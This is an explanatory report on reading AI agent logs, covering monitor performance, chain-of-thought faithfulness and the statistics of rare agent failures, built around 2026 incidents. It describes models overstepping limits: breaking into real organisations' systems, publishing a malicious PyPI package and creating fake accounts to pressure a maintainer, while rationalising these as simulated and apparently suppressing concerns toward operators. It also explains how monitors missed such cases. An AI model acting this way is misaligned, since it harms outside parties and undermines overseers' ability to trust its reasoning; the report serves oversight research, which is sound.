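A search for unexpected internet access would be a poor way to find such a case. The task was to use real webpages, so the connection was presumably intended, and filling in forms is normal for a web agent. To recognise the problem, a reader has to understand that this form is for submitting evidence about a murder and that the model has none, which a list of web addresses wouldn't show.

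### What automated readers find and what they miss

Researchers have turned to automated log reading mainly because a test score usually records only whether the agent completed the task. If one travel-booking agent books nothing and another pays for a flight to the wrong city, both have failed, but the second failure costs the traveller money. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used automated log analysis and found that agents with identical accuracy could behave very differently and carry very different risks. They also found that agents sometimes recovered from failed tool calls, which a final score doesn't show.

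Their analysis also uncovered a mistake in TAU-bench, which tests agents on customer service. The test came with a ready-made agent whose instructions included some worked examples. The researchers saw in the logs that these examples were actual test questions, so the agent had seen part of the test in advance. They found this only after they had finished evaluating the agent, and they removed the agent from their analysis. Someone with only the scores would have had no obvious reason to suspect a leak.

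*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses the airline part of the same test as its case study. A program plays the customer in these conversations and can make mistakes, so an agent may fail because the program gave it wrong information. The logs make it possible to separate such cases from the agent's own errors. The paper accepts that the methods for reading logs are imperfect and that reading logs isn't enough to make a test trustworthy. It argues that logs still hold information that results alone can't provide, and that analysing them costs far less than running more tests.

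Tools such as Transluce's Docent can now search and summarize large sets of transcripts, but it is less clear how far to trust their findings. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists as open problems whether logs contain enough evidence and whether people draw valid conclusions from them.

Researchers need transcripts for which they already know the answer to measure how much an automated reader misses. Anthropic's incidents provided a few, and the company tested two of its existing systems on the first three incidents. One is an "offline" monitor, which reads transcripts after the event. It consists of Claude Opus 4.8, instructed to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour, followed by a filter. The other checks each proposed action before it runs. It is the classifier behind "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

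| Model in the incident | What the offline monitor flagged | Actions that auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 1% of actions | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 50% of actions during the attack | 55% |
| Research model | Only text in which the model described the harm | 7% |

Anthropic concludes that the offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. A one percent flag rate over 1,881 actions is about 19 flags. If the monitor flags actions in harmless runs at a similar rate, almost every run of that length will have some flags, and these 19 won't stand out.

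The monitor did badly because it read the model's stated reasoning along with its actions. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. In the research model's transcript, however, the monitor would have missed the incident without the reasoning, because it flagged only the passage in which the model noted the harm.

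A sensible company would therefore run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and accept the extra cost and false alarms. Combining different systems would also help, because auto mode did best on the transcript that the offline monitor missed and failed on the research model's transcript, which the offline monitor caught. Three incidents are too few to give a general error rate for either system, but they do show that a monitor can miss a serious case almost completely.

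A monitor can also catch every incident and still be useless if it flags harmless runs too. Anthropic's classifiers for cyber misuse flagged more than 40% of the steps in each of the three transcripts. But they started flagging within the first 7,000 tokens, before the models had done anything wrong, because the instructions called for hacking. They would presumably also flag a harmless run of the same exercise. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers or auto mode in its hacking tests because they flag too much.

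A correct flag has no effect if the person who receives it doesn't believe it. Before the incidents, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some flawed training exercises, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives. Anthropic acknowledges that flawed exercises stayed in use longer than they should have as a result. These warnings were about training exercises, not break-ins, but anyone who has to check thousands of reports, most of them wrong, can easily dismiss a correct one.

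### Checks that work in time

The transcripts were still worth keeping. Anthropic used them to find a break-in seven months after it happened and to notify the organisation affected. Without the transcripts, the two organisations that had noticed nothing might never have learned that a model had been in their systems. Researchers could also restart the models from points in the old transcripts to test what had influenced them, which would have been impossible with only a list of tool names and times.

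Anthropic has since added checks that can stop an agent before a review. A new classifier detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also built a similar classifier for training and extended its offline monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents. Anthropic reports that the blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the 2026 incidents, but it built them with those incidents in mind, so this result doesn't show how well they would catch a new kind of failure.

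Such a classifier could easily miss a failure like the Philadelphia tip, since the model neither escaped nor gained unexpected access. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the October cases by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. That response didn't depend on anyone reading logs. Most companies that deploy agents can't do the same, because an agent that books travel, for example, has to reach real airlines and hotels. These companies need a check that can tell a wrong payment from a right one, which is much harder than detecting a connection that shouldn't exist.

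Companies may also lack the means to search their old logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it. A travel company that never searches its agents' logs may therefore have no duty to report any wrong bookings they contain.

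## Does a log show why the agent acted?

Suppose the Lisbon agent pays €780 for a flight after the user approved no more than €600. The log records the payment, but the travel company needs to know the reason for it to prevent another overpayment. If the agent misread the limit, the company could state it more clearly. But the agent may have noted the limit and paid anyway because nothing cheaper was left. In that case a clearer limit wouldn't help, and the harness would have to block the payment.

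The reason for an action also affects how harshly people judge it. They usually treat a deliberate breach as worse than an honest mistake, and call it negligence when someone should have checked and didn't. Nobody can punish an agent, but similar distinctions apply to the companies behind it. A company whose agent often notes a spending limit and then ignores it has a weaker excuse than one whose agent trusted a misleading website once.

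A transcript includes the reasoning the model wrote before acting, which often seems to explain why it acted. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in July 2026 to explain why its models had broken into real companies' systems, but by September it had changed its explanation.

### How stated reasoning relates to an action

A model's reasoning is part of its input when it writes the tool call, so the reasoning can influence the action. Anthropic showed this with the unreleased research model that stopped its attack after recognising a real company. Researchers restarted the model from that point many times, a method called resampling, and it backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. It backed off every time when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never when they used a statement that the internet was simulated.

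An agent's logged reasoning may not mention everything that influenced its action. The model calculates each token from all of its input, including its instructions, the tool results and its own earlier actions, and any of these can affect a tool call without appearing in the reasoning. Suppose a chemistry question comes with a note suggesting that the answer is B. The model answers B with the note and C without it, but its reasoning gives only a chemical argument for B. Researchers call stated reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer. This reasoning is unfaithful, even if the chemical argument is good, because it leaves out the note that changed the answer.

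The problem predates today's agents. AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* describes a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, who found that models often gave answers that didn't match their reasoning. The reasoning was more faithful when the model was smaller or the task harder, probably because a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, as most people need paper for long multiplication. It can solve an easy problem without the text, so the text may have little to do with the answer.

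By 2025, researchers disagreed about how much this mattered. Barez and colleagues published *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, while METR, an independent evaluator, published *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites the METR study.

Both titles can be right, because they concern different uses of the text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone can detect what an agent is doing from the available evidence. If the Lisbon agent writes "The limit is €600, but I'll pay €780", a monitor can catch the overspending even if the reasoning omits the real cause. OpenAI points out that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent, so a better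 monitor may detect more from the same text.

### Anthropic's two explanations

In its July report, Anthropic wrote that the models had believed the real systems they found were part of a simulation. Anthropic called this belief arguably reasonable because the models had been told they had no internet access. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how reliably models act as their developers intend. By that account, the main remedy was a properly sealed test environment.

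In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now said the models had two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a readiness to continue the task even when this could cause harm. A sealed environment would still have prevented the break-ins, but without correcting either fault.

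The explanation changed most for Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and not okay. It later concluded that the internet it was using was not real, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

Anthropic first tested whether the model could recognise evidence that a system was real. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the run, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly labelled the results as real only about 1% of the time (three cases). It described them as part of a simulation 72% of the time and didn't address the question in the other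 27%.

These figures aren't quite comparable, because the copies were asked a direct question and hadn't seen the instructions about internet access. Someone who has been told that a street is a film set will reasonably assume that a policeman there is an actor, so part of the gap may reflect sensible use of context. But the 79% does show that the evidence was recognisable, and a careful agent would have begun to doubt its instructions as the evidence accumulated. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, which Anthropic calls negligent.

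The model also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as signs that the internet was real accumulated. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when it published the package at around action 1,400. Later in the run, the share jumped back to about 40%, just after the harness had replaced the earlier text with a summary. Harnesses use this step, called compaction, when a run outgrows the amount of text a model can read. The jump suggests that the answers depended heavily on what the model had just been reading and writing.

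### Changing the evidence to see whether the action changes

If the model attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence against a simulation should make it attack less often. Anthropic tested this by repeatedly replaying Mythos 5's run from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. In some replays, the researchers added signs of a real system, such as genuine security certificates. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of replays without these signs and 88% with them. It went ahead with actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays either way.

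A much blunter cue did stop the model from publishing the package by its original route in every replay. The researchers added a line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In 22% of these replays, the model looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

The July explanation was partly right, because the model did hold back when it could no longer call the target simulated. But doubt alone didn't stop it. Someone who fires at a shape in the woods, sincerely believing it is probably a deer but possibly a hiker, is still reckless. The model's reasoning said plenty about what was probably true but gave little sign that the model would act the same way despite a possibility of harm.

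Anthropic also looked for signs that the model was holding something back. When the researchers described a question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people, though it says the effect isn't large. But Anthropic also found that the model's answers changed with the wording of questions in general, so the rise may be due to the new wording rather than the promise of privacy.

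When the model's answers acknowledged some chance of harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it retracted this and claimed that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7% of cases.

Another test pointed to a cause that a model is unlikely to write down. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When three turns of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic suspects that the model continues partly because it has already been continuing, and finds reasons to justify doing so.

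For Claude Opus 4.7, the stated reasoning proved a better guide. That model wrote that the company it was attacking was real but belonged to the exercise. If this was the operative reason, more evidence that the company was real shouldn't matter, while evidence that the attack was unauthorised should. That is roughly what happened:

| Addition to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
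|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The two models therefore needed different corrections. A reader who took both transcripts at face value would have been right about only one model, and no one could have told which from the reasoning alone.

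### How far the tests can be trusted

Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders to classify what the models wrote, and its staff couldn't check every judgement. It has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient in one condition will probably be so in the other. The evidence for a large rise is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact rates of 11% and 88%. The edited transcripts also can't fully reproduce the original environment. Each replay begins after the model has already done some of the bad behaviour being studied, so some of it may carry over.

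The researchers tried to avoid relying on the model's own account by examining its internal calculations. One of their tools turns these into short descriptions in words. In 44 of the 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had referred to its surroundings as simulated, the tool's descriptions contained a signal that the surroundings were real. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

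Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The resampling tests partly avoid that dispute because they can show that a plain statement changes the action and a certificate doesn't, whether or not "belief" is the right word for what happens in the model between input and action.

### A second investigation, with the same model

In July 2026, during a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

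AISI was more careful than Anthropic had been about what the model believed. In its first report, in August, AISI called the evidence "a mixed picture", according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. AISI published its full analysis in October.

For that analysis, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment before the model submitted the code. They gave it a summary of the run so far, as a harness would after a compaction, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some trials the model continued the task, with simulated tool results so that nothing reached the internet. In others the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

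The additions changed the agent's answers but not its conduct. With about four of them, it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it continued the attack in every trial, if preparations count as part of the attack. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 trials.

This result looks harsher than Anthropic's, where one plain line was enough to keep the model off its original route. The position of the text may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool result, while AISI put its additions in a summary that the model had read before many turns of new work. Anthropic's reminder became much less effective after three turns.

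The experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues can't settle whether the model knew it was doing harm during the attack. It may have known and carried on regardless, but they suggest another possibility, that its safety training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. In that case, the question prompted a fresh, sensible judgement that the model had not made during the attack. Either way, if the travel company asks its agent about the €780 payment and the agent replies that it should have respected the limit, the company learns very little about why the agent paid or whether it will do so again.

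Other models showed the same mismatch, though its size depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three models still showed a clear gap.

The investigation also examined the model's arguments, and the researchers listed 15 kinds of justification they considered clearly invalid. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers about whether the maintainer was real, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such a file. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable models did. The researchers call this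 "motivated reasoning", because confusion alone would presumably also produce some bad arguments that the maintainer was real. However, the researchers may have missed arguments of that kind, because they knew the maintainer was real and people are less likely to notice bad arguments for conclusions they agree with.

Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In the other runs, a reader can't tell whether the model gave no weight to the harm or wrote nothing about it, just as a log with no approval field doesn't show whether anyone approved an action.

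### Why investigators still want the reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clear way to verify what the models wrote about themselves, but they also say that reading the reasoning was crucial to understanding the incident. Even after what it learned about Mythos 5, Anthropic still trusts stated reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods. Its explanation is that researchers have the most experience interpreting this kind of text, but that experience doesn't guarantee that the text is accurate.

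Stated reasoning is strong evidence that a consideration came up. About 1,300 actions before it published the package, Mythos 5 wrote that an upload to the real PyPI would be wrong. A log of tool calls would have shown the upload but not that thought. For someone deciding whether there was a warning that a monitor could have acted on, this passage matters more than what the model actually believed.

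The text also shows a good deal of misconduct. Jordan Taylor, one of the AISI investigators, wrote in a personal comment on a May 2026 report that models that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught, for example through their reasoning or because they admit it. Taylor called current oversight "Not great, not terrible". Motivated reasoning is harder to catch because the model describes the action as harmless in the text, so Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

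### Is visible reasoning becoming less informative?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) recommended that developers invest in monitoring stated reasoning but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". By autumn, developers were more cautious. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as acknowledging "a substantial decrease" in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though it still considered the reasoning legible and informative.

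AISI has tracked the change across models from several developers. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One of these properties is the need to write things down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the models tested before it could only solve problems that would take the student up to about six minutes.

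If a model writes faithful reasoning mainly when it needs to, investigators may not find its reasons for simple decisions in the log. A person can tell in a second whether €780 is more than €600, so a current model can certainly do it without writing anything. Many of the decisions that matter after an incident are about this simple, such as whether a target is in scope or whether the user agreed. But publishing the PyPI package took Mythos 5 more than a thousand actions, and it would be surprising if a model could do all of that without writing notes. So investigators may still be able to reconstruct what an agent was trying to do after they can no longer learn why it thought a particular step was acceptable.

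AISI also found that recent models are better able to control what their written reasoning contains when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. It gave no figures on how often models control their reasoning this way in ordinary use.

### What a company has to work with

Most companies that deploy agents see less of the reasoning than these investigators did. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what the large developers provided at the time. Anthropic could return the raw reasoning, a summary written by a model, or nothing. OpenAI's reasoning models, up to GPT-5.5, returned only summaries. Google displayed the full text in its own console but sent customers' software only a coded signature. Even when the reasoning includes the real cause, a summary may omit it. AISI had the full reasoning of every model it analysed. For two Claude models, its other trials had produced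 only summaries, so it ran 100 extra trials of each to get the full reasoning.

The travel company can still use the most useful part of the method. If it has kept the full input and the developer still offers the same version of the model, it can restart its agent many times from just before the €780 payment. It could repeat the €600 limit in the latest message in half of the replays and leave the transcript unchanged in the other half. If the agent overspends much less often with the reminder, the company has found a change that helps, even if it never learns why the agent overspent.

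## How much can past runs tell us about the next one?

The travel company's replays can measure how often its agent overspends when restarted from one point in one booking. The company also needs to know how often the agent will overspend in future bookings, most of which will differ from this one. A single log is poor evidence of that rate, because the same request could have led to many other runs.

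### One run out of many possible runs

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, includes a task about reimbursing expenses. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on it in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Someone who read the log of only one run could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well the agent can do the task.

In the same way, a log can make an agent look safer than it is. The log of Anthropic's research model shows it calling off its attack, but it did so in only 5.5% of the replays. Each replay lasted at most ten actions, so the model might have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But whatever kept it going for the first ten actions may also have kept it going for the next ten, in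 which case it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic is unsure which is more likely.

These replays began in the middle of a run that had already gone wrong. To see how often fresh runs go wrong, Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises like the one in the Mythos 5 incident, with no solution inside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, Claude Opus 5 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 33%. If each model had 150 runs, the margins of error are about six to eight percentage points. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is then too large to be chance, but the two-point difference between the newer models could be.

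These figures also don't show how often the models will cause harm in ordinary use. The program that ran the exercises was designed to bring out bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often real work creates similar conditions. If one task in 10,000 did (an invented figure), an 82% rate under those conditions would add about one harmful run in 12,000 tasks.

### What a clean record rules out

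Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack. How reassuring this is depends on the number of runs.

Suppose an agent has the same probability $p$ of failing in every run, and the runs are independent. The probability of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is high, a long clean record would be very surprising, so we can rule out any $p$ that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate we can't rule out satisfies

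$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column of the table below applies each limit to a hypothetical service that handles 10 million tasks a day.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
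|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 million |
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which considers when to let agents act without approval, warns that such limits are easy to misread. The 26% is the highest failure rate that ten clean runs don't rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the first run, the chance of a failure in the eleventh would be one in twelve, or about 8%.

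Anthropic's description of the Hugging Face test doesn't give the number of runs, but one of its error bars suggests roughly 50. A model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, with an error bar from about 26% to 52%. If the production models had the same number of runs, their results, which showed no attacks, are compatible with an attack rate of up to 6%.

A published figure of 0% may not mean that there were no failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that readers can't tell unless the developer also gives the number of runs and how it rounded the figure. In Anthropic's report, for example, a chart puts Mythos 5.1 at 0% on a test of whether models try to break out of a restricted environment, while the text says that it "almost never" tried.

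Ordinary tests are large enough, though, to detect failure rates around 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. The common test AdvBench has 520 prompts. Distinguishing between two low rates takes more prompts. By the paper's formula, 138 prompts without a failure only double the odds that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, and it takes 458 to raise those odds tenfold.

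Companies also collect clean runs while a person still approves each action. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that these runs may be evidence of the reviewer's reliability rather than the agent's. If the travel company's staff rejected every overpayment, its agent could complete 3,000 bookings without overpaying and still start to overpay once the staff stop checking.

### Many users and long tasks

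An agent that fails on 0.1% of tasks would fail 10,000 times a day if it handled 10 million tasks a day. Three thousand test runs without a failure can't rule out that rate. To support a limit of one failure per million tasks, testers would need about 3 million runs without a failure, which would cost $3 million at a hypothetical price of a dollar each. Even then, the agent could fail ten times a day, which may be acceptable if it books the wrong hotel but not if it deletes a company's database.

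Failures also accumulate within a run. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, independently, and every step matters, it completes a 100-step task with probability

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.905,$$

or about 90%. With 99% reliability per step, the figure drops to 37%. A short test can hide this problem. The 99% agent would complete 92% of eight-step tasks but only 72% of 32-step tasks.

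*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured success on tasks of different lengths and found roughly this geometric decline. But the reliability of each step may change during a run. In *Staying on Task* (2026), the best model's accuracy fell from 90.9% on texts of about 4,000 tokens to 55.4% at 128,000. The models generally understood what to do but lost their place in the text. Multiplying the success rate of early steps will overestimate how often an agent succeeds if the same thing happens in its later steps, and underestimate it if the agent notices and corrects its mistakes.

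The length of the test runs therefore matters as much as their number. If the travel company's agent completes 300 ten-step bookings without a failure, the limit on the failure rate for another ten-step booking is 1%. If the agent plans a family's holiday in 100 steps, and each step is as risky as before, the limit rises to 9.5%.

### When a thousand runs count as fifty

All these limits assume independent runs, but testers often repeat the same few scenarios. Suppose the travel company tests 25 scenarios, such as a sold-out hotel or a fare that rises at checkout, and runs each one 40 times. If none of the 1,000 runs fails, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.3%. But an agent that copes with the sold-out hotel once will probably cope with it again, so the second run adds less information than the first. And if none of the scenarios includes a cancelled flight, repeating them doesn't show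 how the agent would handle one.

A standard correction estimates how many independent runs would be worth as much:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of runs, $m$ is the number of runs per scenario, and $r$ is the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios, with the rest coming from chance within each scenario. At $r = 0$, all 1,000 runs count. At $r = 1$, repeats of a scenario always end the same way, so only 25 count. At $r = 0.5$,

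$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1{,}000}{1 + 39 \times 0.5} \approx 49,$$

and zero failures allow a rate of about 6%, twenty times the limit the company first calculated.

These figures are illustrative, and the correction is only approximate for rare failures. The company also can't estimate $r$ from a test in which every run succeeded, because the results don't vary. It has to assume a value or use one from another test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that statistical certificates for multi-step tasks hold only under assumptions that audits don't test.

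Developers count their runs in ways that make this problem hard to correct. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* examined developers' published results of zero or near zero. OpenAI counted repeated attempts at a single task, Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. For a single task with $r = 0.5$, the effective number of runs never exceeds two, however many attempts there are.

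The company would learn more about its overall failure rate from running 1,000 different bookings once each than from running 25 bookings 40 times each. But repeats can help separate inconsistent behaviour from differences between questions, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) used 64 trials per question to do this. Repeats also help in comparing two versions of an agent. If half the variation in single-run scores reflects real differences between set-ups, averaging four runs of each set-up raises that share to 80%, according to a formula in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026).

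### How consistent agents have been

The broadest recent measurements come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline tasks from TAU-bench, running each task five times. They scored the consistency of the outcome as

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2,$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

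Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, lists average consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87. The most accurate agent completed 80% of tasks and scored 0.85 for consistency. An agent would get about that score if all five runs had the same outcome on 77% of tasks and split four to one on the other 23%. So even for this agent, one run would often be a poor guide to the next. An earlier draft of the study scored every task with mixed results as zero, so its figures were too low.

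The corrected scores are easy to misread too. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task would average 0.2, although its true consistency is zero. An agent can also score well by failing every time. The least accurate agent in the table completed 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80.

Rabanser and colleagues measured overall reliability by combining consistency with how well an agent copes with changed conditions and how well it predicts its own success. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, and today's best models may do better. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), published in November, repeats that consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy, but it cites this study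 rather than newer measurements.

Many models coped well with faulty tools but did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. An agent's record with one phrasing may therefore not predict how well it serves customers who write differently. Recent models had become better at estimating their overall success rate, but on the airline tasks most models' confidence in a particular answer was no better than chance at picking out the wrong ones. The travel company therefore can't rely on its agent to identify which bookings to check.

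Severe violations of the airline's rules were rare, and recent models broke the rules less often. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which is discouraging for a company whose agent pays for flights.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Some failures are so rare that testers may never see one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The models' safety ranking also changed with more answers per request. Llama looked as safe as Qwen2.5-7B on single answers, but did worse once each request had more than 1,000 answers.

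Ten thousand answers per request is expensive, so the researchers used a method called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more likely, collected answers from this unsafe version, and then corrected for the change. The estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $k$ is the number of answers, $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $p$ and $q$ are its probabilities under the original and the altered model. Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful answers out of 500, each of them 1,000 times likelier than in the original. Each one then counts as a thousandth of an answer, and the estimated rate is $0.05/500$, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues did estimate rates of about that size from 500 answers, and overall needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than with plain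 repetition.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion by training an altered model to produce them. In the setting where results were easiest to check, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain repetition for events rarer than one in 10 million. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples each, 95% fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, so an estimate of one in 100 million could mean anything from one in 6 million to one in 1.6 billion. That may be precise enough to tell whether a failure will happen daily or once in several years.

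Neither method is ready for the travel company to use. Checking such rare events takes many samples, so Yang and colleagues worked with models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a developer has but most buyers don't. Both also estimate the rate for only one input, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change that rate by several orders of magnitude.

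Another approach extrapolates from a small set of inputs to a large one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measured how likely each request was to produce a harmful answer, and how the highest probability grew with the number of requests. It used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains a model so that a small sample predicts its worst cases more accurately.

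### When logs from real use give a good estimate

A company with millions of users may not need such methods, because its logs already contain far more runs than any test. If the service with 10 million daily tasks has a failure rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 100,000 logs will contain about 100 failures. The count would usually fall between 80 and 120, so the company could estimate the rate to within about 20%. The logs also contain real customer requests that testers might never think of.

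Reviewing a sample of past runs works for estimating the rate of failures that are fairly common and easy to recognise in the log. A payment above the approved amount is easy to recognise if the log contains both figures. A misleading description of a hotel is much harder to spot, and a reviewer who catches only half of such cases will report half the true rate. The sample also has to be random. Complaints would give a poor estimate because some travellers won't notice an overpayment and others won't bother to report it.

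The same sample would probably contain no cases of a failure that happens once in a million tasks. The company would have to search all 10 million logs to find about ten cases a day, and false reports could easily outnumber the real cases, as Anthropic's search of its transcripts suggests.

Old logs can also help predict how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes past conversations with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next reply in each, and counts how many replies are bad. The developer can publish the expected rate before release and compare it with the actual rate afterwards. Outsiders can then check the forecast, which they can do with few other safety claims.

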